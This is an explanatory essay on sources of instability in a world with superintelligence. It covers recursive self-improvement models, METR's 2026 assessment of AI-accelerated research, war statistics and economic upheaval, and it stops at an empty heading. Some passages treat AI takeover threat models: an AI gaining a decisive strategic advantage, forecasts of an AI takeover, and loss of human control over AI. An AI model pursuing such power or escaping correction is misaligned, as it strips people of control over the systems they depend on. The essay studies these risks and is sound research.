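# Sources of instability in a world with superintelligence: self-improving AI, economic upheaval and war

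## What stability means, and what could be unstable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well and as cheaply as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans, or than whole human organisations, in nearly every field. Neither exists yet. Many researchers who expect them worry that their arrival would destabilise the political order of the time, mostly through three processes: AI that speeds up its own development, an economy that grows far faster than institutions can adjust, and war between great powers that fear losing their position. Other writers expect superintelligence to produce a political order too stable to change, and some doubt that there will be any explosive change.

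Both definitions concern work and its price, and leave open whether the machine is conscious. Price matters because a program that did an accountant's job for fifty times an accountant's salary would not replace accountants. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a long study of how durable institutions could become with AGI's help, requires an AGI to match any particular human on every task in both quality and cost. Definitions of superintelligence vary more in wording than in substance. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes general AI "greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans". The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a small research group called the AI Futures Project, uses the working definition "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". The comparison with organisations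 belongs in the definition because organisations hold most power, and an AI that outdid every individual might still be no match for a ministry until many copies of it worked together.

### A feature, a disturbance and a length of time

Finnveden and colleagues call an institution, or any other feature of the world, very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. They mean the probability that a hypothetical observer would give after watching the histories of millions of civilisations similar to ours, if that observer still had to treat the weather and the DNA of future people as random.

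This separates two kinds of doubt that people often confuse. Someone may think a regime is 50% likely to be very stable, meaning that it is either durable or not and they can't tell which. Or they may think that even the best-informed observer would give the regime a 50% chance of surviving, which means it is not stable.

An institution can also be stable against some things and not others. A constitution might survive any coup but still change when voters pass an amendment, as its drafters presumably intended. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to build institutions that are stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

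Stability also depends on the time span considered. A peace with a 1% chance of breaking down each year has about a 90% chance of lasting a decade, a 37% chance of lasting a century, and roughly one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. A finance minister could reasonably call that peace stable, but someone thinking about the future of the species could not, because they have to consider much longer periods.

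So "would a world with superintelligence be stable?" has no answer until somebody names the feature, the disturbance and the period. The features most at stake are these:

- **Peace between great powers**, meaning that the states with the largest economies and armed forces do not fight one another directly.
- **Working government at home**, meaning a state that can keep order, enforce its laws and change its leaders by its own rules.
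- **Human control over AI**, meaning that people can still correct or switch off the AI systems they depend on.

One kind of stability can last while another fails. Britain's government kept working through both world wars, even though peace between the great powers had collapsed. A peaceful and orderly world might still lose control by handing so many decisions to AI that nobody could take them back.

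### Instability, speed and disaster

A tyranny that lasts is stable but bad. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war, and its fall was good. AI could make such regimes more durable. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance might let a regime survive without the support of wider elites or the public. Anyone who argues that superintelligence would be harmful because it would bring instability therefore also needs to argue that what it would disrupt is worth keeping.

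Speed is also different from instability. Suppose output grew tenfold in ten years and most people changed jobs, but the borders, the constitution and the election schedule stayed the same. That would be an industrial revolution at several times the historical pace, but by the definition above it would be stable, at least in terms of peace and government. Speed may well cause instability, but we need evidence to know whether it does and how strongly.

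Catastrophe is also distinct from instability, since a pandemic could kill tens of millions of people and leave every government in office. Extinction is harder to classify. It ends peace, government and human control all at once, so none of them was stable against whatever caused it, but the condition that follows is permanent. Finnveden and colleagues handle this with the idea of lock-in. A feature of the long-run future locks in at a given time if it was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are possible afterwards. Their examples include human extinction and a wave of space colonisation by independent groups in different directions, after which global coordination is permanently impossible.

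Finnveden and colleagues chose this definition over an older one from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". They object that what counts as "impossible" depends on who is trying. If people build an AI that dislikes a certain change, it is unclear whether the change is impossible or just something the AI will never choose. Their own definition avoids this problem by using only probabilities. But they admit that it gives the same label to a society that rashly locks in its first guess about how to live and one that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

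### The transition and the long run

Whether the world is stable is a separate question for two periods, the transition and the long run. The transition runs from the point where AI does a large share of the work of improving AI to the point where superintelligence exists and the world has adapted to it, or failed to. It might take months or decades. The long run is everything afterwards. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that last for millions of years.

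One could expect a violent transition followed by a calm long run, or a smooth transition into an order that later decays. But what happens in the transition can determine what comes after. Bostrom and colleagues make the same division when they discuss "turbulence", the strain that fast and large changes put on existing institutions. They write that its costs could be temporary losses of welfare or a higher risk of worse long-term outcomes. During a bad decade, it may be hard to tell whether people will recover from it or whether it will have permanent effects.

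### Where the three worries come from

The worry about self-improving AI is nearly as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012), quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that once machine thinking had begun, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the argument its standard form in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would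 "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

The loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do part or all of the research that produces better AI systems. An intelligence explosion would happen if the loop were strong enough to make progress accelerate sharply. Good's argument gives a reason to expect the loop but not any particular speed, since each round of improvement might be harder than the last. The mathematics of self-improvement is largely about how fast the loop would run. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a forecast that Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good*, an entry in an online register of AI predictions, marks as incorrect.

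Good called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes this passage in *Superintelligence* (2014), much of which is about what happens if that condition isn't met. Bostrom compares people facing such a machine to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

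The economic worry starts with the low cost of these same machines. Bostrom and colleagues consider general AI that can replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and they think growth rates could then rise by several orders of magnitude. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that the economy might double every year or even every month once human-level machines arrived. Over the past century, output per person took about 35 years to double. Such a jump in growth is an economic explosion. It could make nearly everyone richer, but it could also threaten political order. One reason is that governments may rush through bad rules or find that good ones no longer fit. Another is what they call reshuffling, which takes two forms. In concentration, income or influence becomes more unequal, for instance because income shifts from wages to the owners of capital. In permutation,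 different people and countries end up on top. Permutation gets less attention, but it may be more dangerous for political order because the losers start out with money, offices and armies. Bostrom and colleagues think extreme versions of both forms are more likely in a machine intelligence revolution than in ordinary times, though they do not say that either form is likely.

Military power could also shift, which leads to the paper's third worry. A strong first-mover advantage in superintelligence could give one state, company or AI a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals if it chooses. Rivals who see that coming have a motive to race, and developers in a race have a motive to skimp on safety research and testing. Rivals may also have a motive to attack while they still can. These motives are less restrained between states than within one, because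 international institutions are weaker, cultural cohesion is lower, and a well-considered treaty or norm typically takes years or decades to put in place. Existing agreements might weaken in the meantime. However, Bostrom and colleagues think that one actor with the power to impose order might be preferable to a catastrophic failure of coordination, such as the spread of a cheap doomsday weapon.

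They assume that superintelligence will arrive and ask what would follow. This assumption seemed remote to most people when the first version of their paper appeared in 2016, but it has since become much less so.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it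 found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. By the definition given above, recursive self-improvement has therefore begun, with AI doing part of the work, but it is still unclear whether it will turn into an explosion.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, and relies heavily on tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.

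In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review.

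Forecasts changed quickly after that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, 2027 will be the year an AI researcher becomes so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. In August, the most bullish of these forecasters gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI as defined here, at 35–65% before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many others are sceptical.

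These forecasts are less independent than they look, because the METR assessment prompted so many of them. But recent experience gives little reason to dismiss them as hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and only by a little. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow, which could leave governments with less warning when they need more of it.

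## Does faster progress bring more frequent upheaval?

The most general argument that superintelligence would destabilise the world has three premises: technological and social change helps to cause wars and revolutions, AI will make such change much faster, and human institutions will not speed up to match. If all three are true, people should expect more upheaval per year, and should expect to handle it worse. The argument does not depend on how any particular collapse would happen.

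In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues argue that wars and major shifts of power come largely from social processes and technological progress, and that faster thinking would accelerate both. If wars and power shifts sped up in proportion, people would see "a lot of turmoil during a single year".

### A century in a decade

The fullest statement is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. They expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. They estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because each year companies get roughly ten times as much work of a given quality from the same chips and increase their computing power about 2.5-fold. This growth has little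 effect on the world's total research effort while AI does a tiny share of it, but once AI does as much research as people do, the total would start to multiply every year.

Whether progress would accelerate that much is disputed, but it would be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields like mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, considers societal change 10 or even 100 times faster than today's. It also points out that digital scientists would soon be limited by their inability to do physical work, which makes robots the next constraint. This constraint is relevant to war because building weapons requires physical work.

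To illustrate a tenfold speed-up, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts land on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Second World War lasts around seven months, and thirty colonies become independent within a year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

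If everything sped up equally, including people, the same history would run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, but say that the trouble comes from whatever doesn't speed up. They suggest imagining the century at its normal speed, but with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Without the third premise, a compressed century would contain as many wars as a slow one, just closer together. People alive at the time would see more war in their lifetimes, but humanity would not go through more of it on the way to a given level of technology. The total would rise only if people handled each crisis worse than they would have with more time.

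### The arithmetic

In the earlier example, a peace had a 1% chance of breaking down each year, and so about a 10% chance of ending in a great-power war within a decade. If a hundred years of change happened in that decade, and the risk came entirely from the change, the chance of war would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The true base rate may be higher. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller counted about two systemic wars (wars that involve the leading states together, like the two world wars) per century over the past five centuries, or about a 2% chance per year. Coulson (2022), in *On (the Likelihood of) War*, used a different catalogue of conflicts and estimated that large-scale wars occur more than once every ninety years.

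It is unlikely that all of the risk depends on technology. If a share *f* of it speeds up tenfold and the rest keeps to the calendar, a decade carries as much risk as 10(1 − *f*) + 100*f* ordinary years:

| Share of the risk that follows technology | Equivalent ordinary years | Chance of war in the decade, at 1% a year | At 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10% | 18% |
| A tenth | 19 | 17% | 32% |
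| Half | 55 | 42% | 67% |
| All | 100 | 63% | 87% |

Even if only a tenth of the risk of war depends on the pace of technological progress, the risk nearly doubles. So a sceptic has to argue that the link between technology and war is very weak, not just that wars have other causes too.

### Does war follow technology or the calendar?

The industrial revolution offers a rough test of whether faster progress brings more frequent upheaval. 80,000 Hours puts economic growth at perhaps 0.1% a year in the agricultural era and over 1% during the industrial revolution, a rise of about tenfold. If growth is a fair proxy for the speed of technological change, and the frequency of wars is proportional to that speed, wars should have become several times more frequent.

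Large wars have not become more frequent since 1500. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) found that the gaps between conflicts that killed more than 25,000 people fit a constant yearly rate, with no trend over that period. Among the great powers, war became rarer. According to *The Past and Future of War*, they were at war 95% of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71% of the time in the eighteenth, and 29% of the time between 1815 and 1914. Those percentages depend on both how often wars began and how long they lasted, but Levy, in *War in the Modern Great Power System*, counted the wars themselves and also found that they became less frequent, though more serious in every respect except duration.

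The number of wars does not seem to rise in step with the pace of change, but faster change could still make war more likely. Other factors, such as better diplomacy or stronger states, may have made war less frequent while technology made it more frequent. The industrial acceleration also took generations, which gave governments time to adapt, whereas an AI acceleration might take only a few years.

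Harrison and Wolf (2011), in *The Frequency of Wars*, offer the best statistical case for a link. They found that the number of pairs of countries in military disputes rose by about 2% a year from 1870 to 2001. They think this is partly because states have become more able to fight. Destructive power has become cheaper, and states can raise more money. No sixteenth-century ruler could raise more than about 5% of national income in central revenue, while the liberal democracies of the early twentieth century could spend half or more on a war. If growing capacity explained the whole rise, and a century of that growth happened in a decade, disputes would become about seven times as common.

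But much of the rise comes from the growing number of countries. The world had fewer than 50 independent states in 1870 and more than 180 by the end of the twentieth century, so the number of possible pairs grew from about 1,000 to over 17,000. The rate of disputes per pair shows no trend. Gleditsch and Pickering (2014), in *Wars are becoming less frequent*, also object that most of these disputes were nothing like wars. In one, Canada seized four American fishing boats in 1997 during a quarrel over salmon quotas. Only about 20% of the disputes in the "use of force" category involved recorded deaths. When Gleditsch and Pickering counted only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, they found a decline in recent decades and no wars between states from 2004 to 2010. This seems to refute the claim that wars have become more frequent, though it leaves open whether technology makes states more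 able to fight.

### Is the peace since 1945 luck?

No war since 1945 has matched the scale of the world wars, and scholars call this period the long peace. If the peace reflects a real fall in the risk of war, the base rate of 1% or 2% is too high, and compressing a century of progress into a decade would multiply a smaller risk.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates Clauset's 2018 analysis of the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War database, which includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the timing is consistent with the same chance of a new war every year. The death tolls of the larger wars fit a power law, a distribution in which most values are small and a few are enormous.

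Clauset then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the real starting dates but giving each war a death toll drawn at random from the historical list. He defined large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There was actually one every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939, and one every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. But 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long as the later period with as few large wars, even though the chance that any given war would be large stayed constant. The same model gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War.

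Clauset calls it a "profound mystery" that war has been so constant while population, technology and the number of states changed so much. For the argument from compressed history, this constancy is only weak evidence that the frequency of war depends on how many years pass rather than how much progress occurs. The rate of large wars halved after 1940, but the test could not distinguish this drop from chance, and it would also miss a moderate effect of technology. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes Clauset's estimate that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a significant trend. The test also covers all states, and Clauset raises the possibility that a real peace among the great powers was offset by wars elsewhere.

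Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion about systemic wars. If the chance of one starting is 2% a year, there is about a 20% chance of getting through eighty years without one, so such a gap would be lucky but not very surprising. The chance falls to about 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, after 150 years, which Mershon Center gives as the time needed to establish a trend. Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* (2019) is less reassuring about smaller conflicts. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, leaving aside the jumps during the world wars, and then fell by more than half. The long rise fits the idea that modern technology breeds conflict, but the later fall does not fit it well, because it followed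 a political event, the end of the Cold War, and came while computers and the internet were spreading quickly.

Other statisticians do find a break. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, looked for changes in the distribution of war sizes without assuming when they happened or what shape the distribution has. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and, less firmly, in the 1830s and 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) reports another estimate of 1950, with 1939 and 1965 also plausible. The answer partly depends on whether one divides deaths by world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found little evidence of a decline in the raw numbers, but found a decline in deaths relative to population. The relative figure is a better measure of an individual's risk,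 though it can fall just because population grows.

These breaks concern how deadly wars are, while the argument from compressed history is about how often they start. A faster century could bring worse wars even if it didn't bring more of them. In Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), Braumoeller estimates that a war that has passed 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as the First World War. Cirillo and Taleb add that people now have the technology to kill everyone, which no earlier war could have done. Spagat, an economist who reviewed Braumoeller's book, thinks its forecasts of far larger wars extend the power law two or three orders of magnitude beyond the data. His criticism of the numbers is fair, but it offers little reassurance about a decade that might produce several new kinds of weapon, because past death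 tolls are weak evidence of how deadly those weapons would be.

### Can people and institutions keep up?

Many causes of upheaval depend on how long people live and how long they take to grow up. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. However fast AI advances, leaders will age at the same rate unless medicine changes that, and new generations of voters will take just as long to grow up. Even technological causes can take effect slowly. The printing press helped spread Protestantism, but Luther's protest came more than sixty years after Gutenberg's first printing, and the Thirty Years' War began a century after that.

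This is a good reason to think the share of risk that follows technology is well below one. But slow causes can also delay upheaval without preventing it. If people take twenty years to react to ten years of change, some of the conflict will come after the burst of progress is over.

The other reply is that AI would also speed up the remedies. It could help governments draft agreements, check whether others are keeping them, and find weaknesses in their own defences before an attacker does. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start building AI tools for negotiation and decision-making now, so that the tools are widely used before the acceleration begins. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rivals could jointly design AI systems to embody a compromise, then give those systems the military means to enforce it. This might allow agreements that fail today because neither side trusts the other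 to keep its word.

How much this helps depends on timing and on who decides. Some dangers may arrive before AI is good enough, or trustworthy enough, to deal with them. People and institutions would also still need time to consider better advice and act on it. An AI adviser might give a president several days' worth of analysis in 20 minutes, but the president would still have only 20 minutes to think about it and persuade anyone else. Governments could remove that bottleneck by letting AI systems make the decisions, but they would then be protecting peace by giving up some human control over AI, which people also want to keep stable.

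Finnveden and colleagues also point out that the prospect of so much turmoil would give people in power a selfish reason to prevent it. Leaders who only wanted to stay safe for the rest of their natural lives might have to make the world much more stable, for instance through central enforcement of international agreements. Rivals would have to agree to this first, and at the pace of past treaties, reaching agreement alone could take most of the decade.

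## Recursive self-improvement: how fast could it go?

Training more scientists would not produce nearly enough research to fit a century of progress into ten years. The main reason to expect such fast progress is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. Its speed depends mostly on how much each improvement helps with the next and how long each round takes.

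### The loop and its three forms

A company starts each round of self-improvement with a working AI system and a stock of chips. Copies of the system propose changes to the training of the next model, write the code, run small experiments to see which changes help, and look for bugs. The company then does one large training run that combines the changes that worked. If the new model is better at research than the old one, or equally good but cheaper to run, the next round starts with more research capacity. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) adds that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

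The new model also has to be better at AI development. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improving AI, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that a better agent isn't necessarily better at improving agents. A model that became much better at handling customer complaints would earn its maker money, but it would do little to shorten the next round of improvement.

AI can improve itself through better software, better chips or more chips. Software is the quickest route because it needs no new factories. Improvements take anywhere from seconds to decades, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). An AI can redesign its scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tasks and tools, in seconds. Developing a better method of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months. Developing a successor to the lithography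 machines that print the finest circuits takes decades.

Research on chips has a long record of high returns. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011 while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold, so each doubling of investment went with nearly five doublings of computing power. The leading AI companies have increased their computing power three- to fourfold a year, and their revenue, which has grown four- to fivefold a year, helps pay for more chips. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence stronger for this hardware loop than for the software loop, but the hardware loop might take 5 to 20 years to transform the world, compared with possibly months for the software loop.

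Forecasters who think software matters most tend to expect an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, and 80,000 Hours describes them as mostly mathematicians, philosophers, physicists and computer scientists. Economists more often expect chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration. A software-driven explosion is the greater worry for political stability because it would give governments less time to react and could start while the rest of the economy looked normal.

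### The growth equation

Most recent models of the software loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technology:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The number β is greater than 0, which means ideas get harder to find once people have used up the easy ones. With a constant number of researchers, technology would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. Jones argued that growth had been steady because better technology had allowed the population to keep growing.

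For AI research, let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power itself. Once AI does all the research, the workforce is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δC^λA^(λ−β). If computing power stays fixed, progress accelerates when λ is larger than β, because every improvement raises the growth rate. Growth is exponential at a steady rate when λ equals β, and progress slows down when λ is smaller.

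If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A takes 2^(−0.3), or about 81%, as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9.7 and the third 7.9, and infinitely many doublings fit into about five years and four months. On a graph, A rises towards a vertical line at that date, which mathematicians call a singularity. If β were 1.1 instead, each doubling would take 23% longer than the last.

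Papers on this subject define *r* differently. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use it for λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates under both definitions when *r* is above 1, but the values differ. If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, Ord's *r* is 1.3 and Eth and Davidson's is 1.6. Below, "returns" means λ/β.

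Returns below 1 would rule out endless acceleration, but there could still be a large burst of progress, and possibly a dangerous year or two. Suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.9, which gives returns of 0.67, and software efficiency has been tripling every year, roughly the recent rate. Then AI becomes able to do research and multiplies the total effort a hundredfold. 80,000 Hours estimates that existing data centres could supply that much labour if AI matched a mid-level engineer. Growth immediately speeds up by a factor of 100^0.6, or about 16. Efficiency rises about 440-fold in the first year, which would have taken five and a half years at the old pace. Growth then gradually slows, returning to the old pace after almost three years, by which time efficiency has risen 10,000-fold. This calculation ignores every bottleneck except ideas getting harder to find.

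The equation also leaves out AI researchers becoming smarter, which is part of what people mean by an intelligence explosion. Because A measures efficiency, Ord says the model describes a "labour explosion", with ever more AI researchers of a fixed quality. The AI could also choose to make the researchers smarter, so Ord thinks the model may give something like a lower bound.

### Why the length of a round matters

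In the equation, every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one, but in practice somebody must first build and train a system that uses it. Ord corrects for this delay by treating the loop as a series of separate rounds, and calls the length of each round the generation time.

This changes the conditions for a singularity. If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the improvements are. Ord proves that a singularity requires both that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and that their improvements add up to infinity. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shorten fast enough to meet the first condition, because their sum is 2, but rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their sum grows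 without limit.

Suppose each round of self-improvement doubles a system's capability, and the first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. After 46.5 months, the system is 32 times as capable. If the times kept halving, capability would become infinite at month 48. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a singularity of this kind in 1985. But if training and testing a new system takes at least a month, capability stays finite and growth settles at one doubling a month, which is still about 4,000-fold (2^12) a year.

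The shortest possible round then largely determines how fast the world would have to adapt:

| Shortest round | Yearly growth if each round adds 50% | Yearly growth if each round adds 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |
| 6 months | 2.3-fold | 4-fold |
| 3 months | 5-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 130-fold | 4,096-fold |

Nuclear physics has a real example of the same effect. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because a small share of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the reaction had multiplied at the same rate without depending on the late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi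 knew the physics well enough to pull out the control rod in small steps, but Yudkowsky warns that nobody understands AI that well.

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have several phases. Growth starts at the pace of human research, then speeds up as AI takes over the work and each round of improvement gets shorter. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues at a much higher but roughly constant rate. It levels off as the AI approaches a limit, which might be far below perfect intelligence. The limit could come from the chips, the basic design of neural networks, or a lack of training data on skills that people rarely write about.

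An intelligence explosion would be hard to recognise from its early growth figures. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10%, 20% and then 30% in successive months, the usual equation would suggest a singularity, but Ord shows that the same pattern also fits growth that never reaches one. The choice of measure also causes confusion. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, would become infinite if the AI did a fairly narrow set of computer tasks perfectly, even if it still learned more slowly than a person.

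Ord's result matters more to mathematicians than to governments and other institutions, which have to cope with the actual speed of progress. A singularity would be a sign that the model had broken down, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real one. But Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring many of the same dangers. The result is useful because it identifies a quantity people can measure, the generation time, and Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report it.

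### How high are the returns?

Eth and Davidson compared how fast various kinds of software had improved with how much research had gone into them. Estimates they used from the research group Epoch AI put the returns to that research at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, 1.4 for computer vision and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Progress in most of these fields, though not in chess, would therefore have accelerated if the software had been able to do its own research.

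In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used such estimates to forecast what would happen once AI could do all AI research. They assumed that returns would start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and fall as software approached its limits. They also assumed that full automation would initially make progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

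If efficiency triples in a normal year, three years of progress means a 27-fold gain. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a company that starts with 10 million digital workers and a year later can run 270 million smarter ones on the same chips. Ten years of progress would mean a gain of about 59,000-fold. The example with monthly doublings, at 4,000-fold a year, amounts to about seven and a half years of progress in one year.

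These percentages are mostly the forecasters' own judgement. Estimated returns range from well below 1 to well above it, and the median is close enough to 1 that a modest error would change the conclusion. The historical data also come from periods when researchers and computing power grew together, so it is hard to separate their effects. Ord adds that behaviour near the threshold depends on tiny differences, while measurements of AI ability are rough. The estimates are good evidence that several years' progress could plausibly happen in one, but they aren't enough to determine whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

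### Would computing power run short?

AIs that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If an intelligence explosion gave a company a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to use the chips.

Slow experiments could limit how much AI speeds up its own development. Suppose that large experiments take up 20% of the time between one model and the next, and that AI does everything else 100 times as fast. The whole process would be only 4.8 times as fast, and even if everything else took no time, it would be only five times as fast. To go faster, the AI would have to learn more from each experiment or make do with smaller ones.

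*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, which is how easily a company can make up for less of one by using more of the other. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace computing power fairly well, but if it is below 1, a shortage of computing power would eventually stop progress, however much labour there was.

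The basic model put the elasticity at about 2.6, which would allow a software explosion. The other model assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest current AI models, and put the elasticity at about zero, which would rule out an explosion.

The disagreement is largely about how big an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, better software eases the chip shortage, because a company that needs a tenth of the chips to train a model of a given quality can run ten times as many experiments. If only experiments at the frontier are informative, each experiment needs more chips with every new generation of models. Whitfill and Wu could not tell which is closer to the truth, because they had only about a decade of data from four companies.

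OpenAI's experience suggests that computing power is already scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, and the chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59% the following week. Work on other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop, evidently because researchers had other experiments waiting for chips. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI removes other bottlenecks.

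A shortage of chips would probably slow a software explosion but not prevent the slower hardware loop. A company with millions of capable AI workers and too few chips would have good reason to use those workers to design better chips and help build more factories.

### Thorstad's objections

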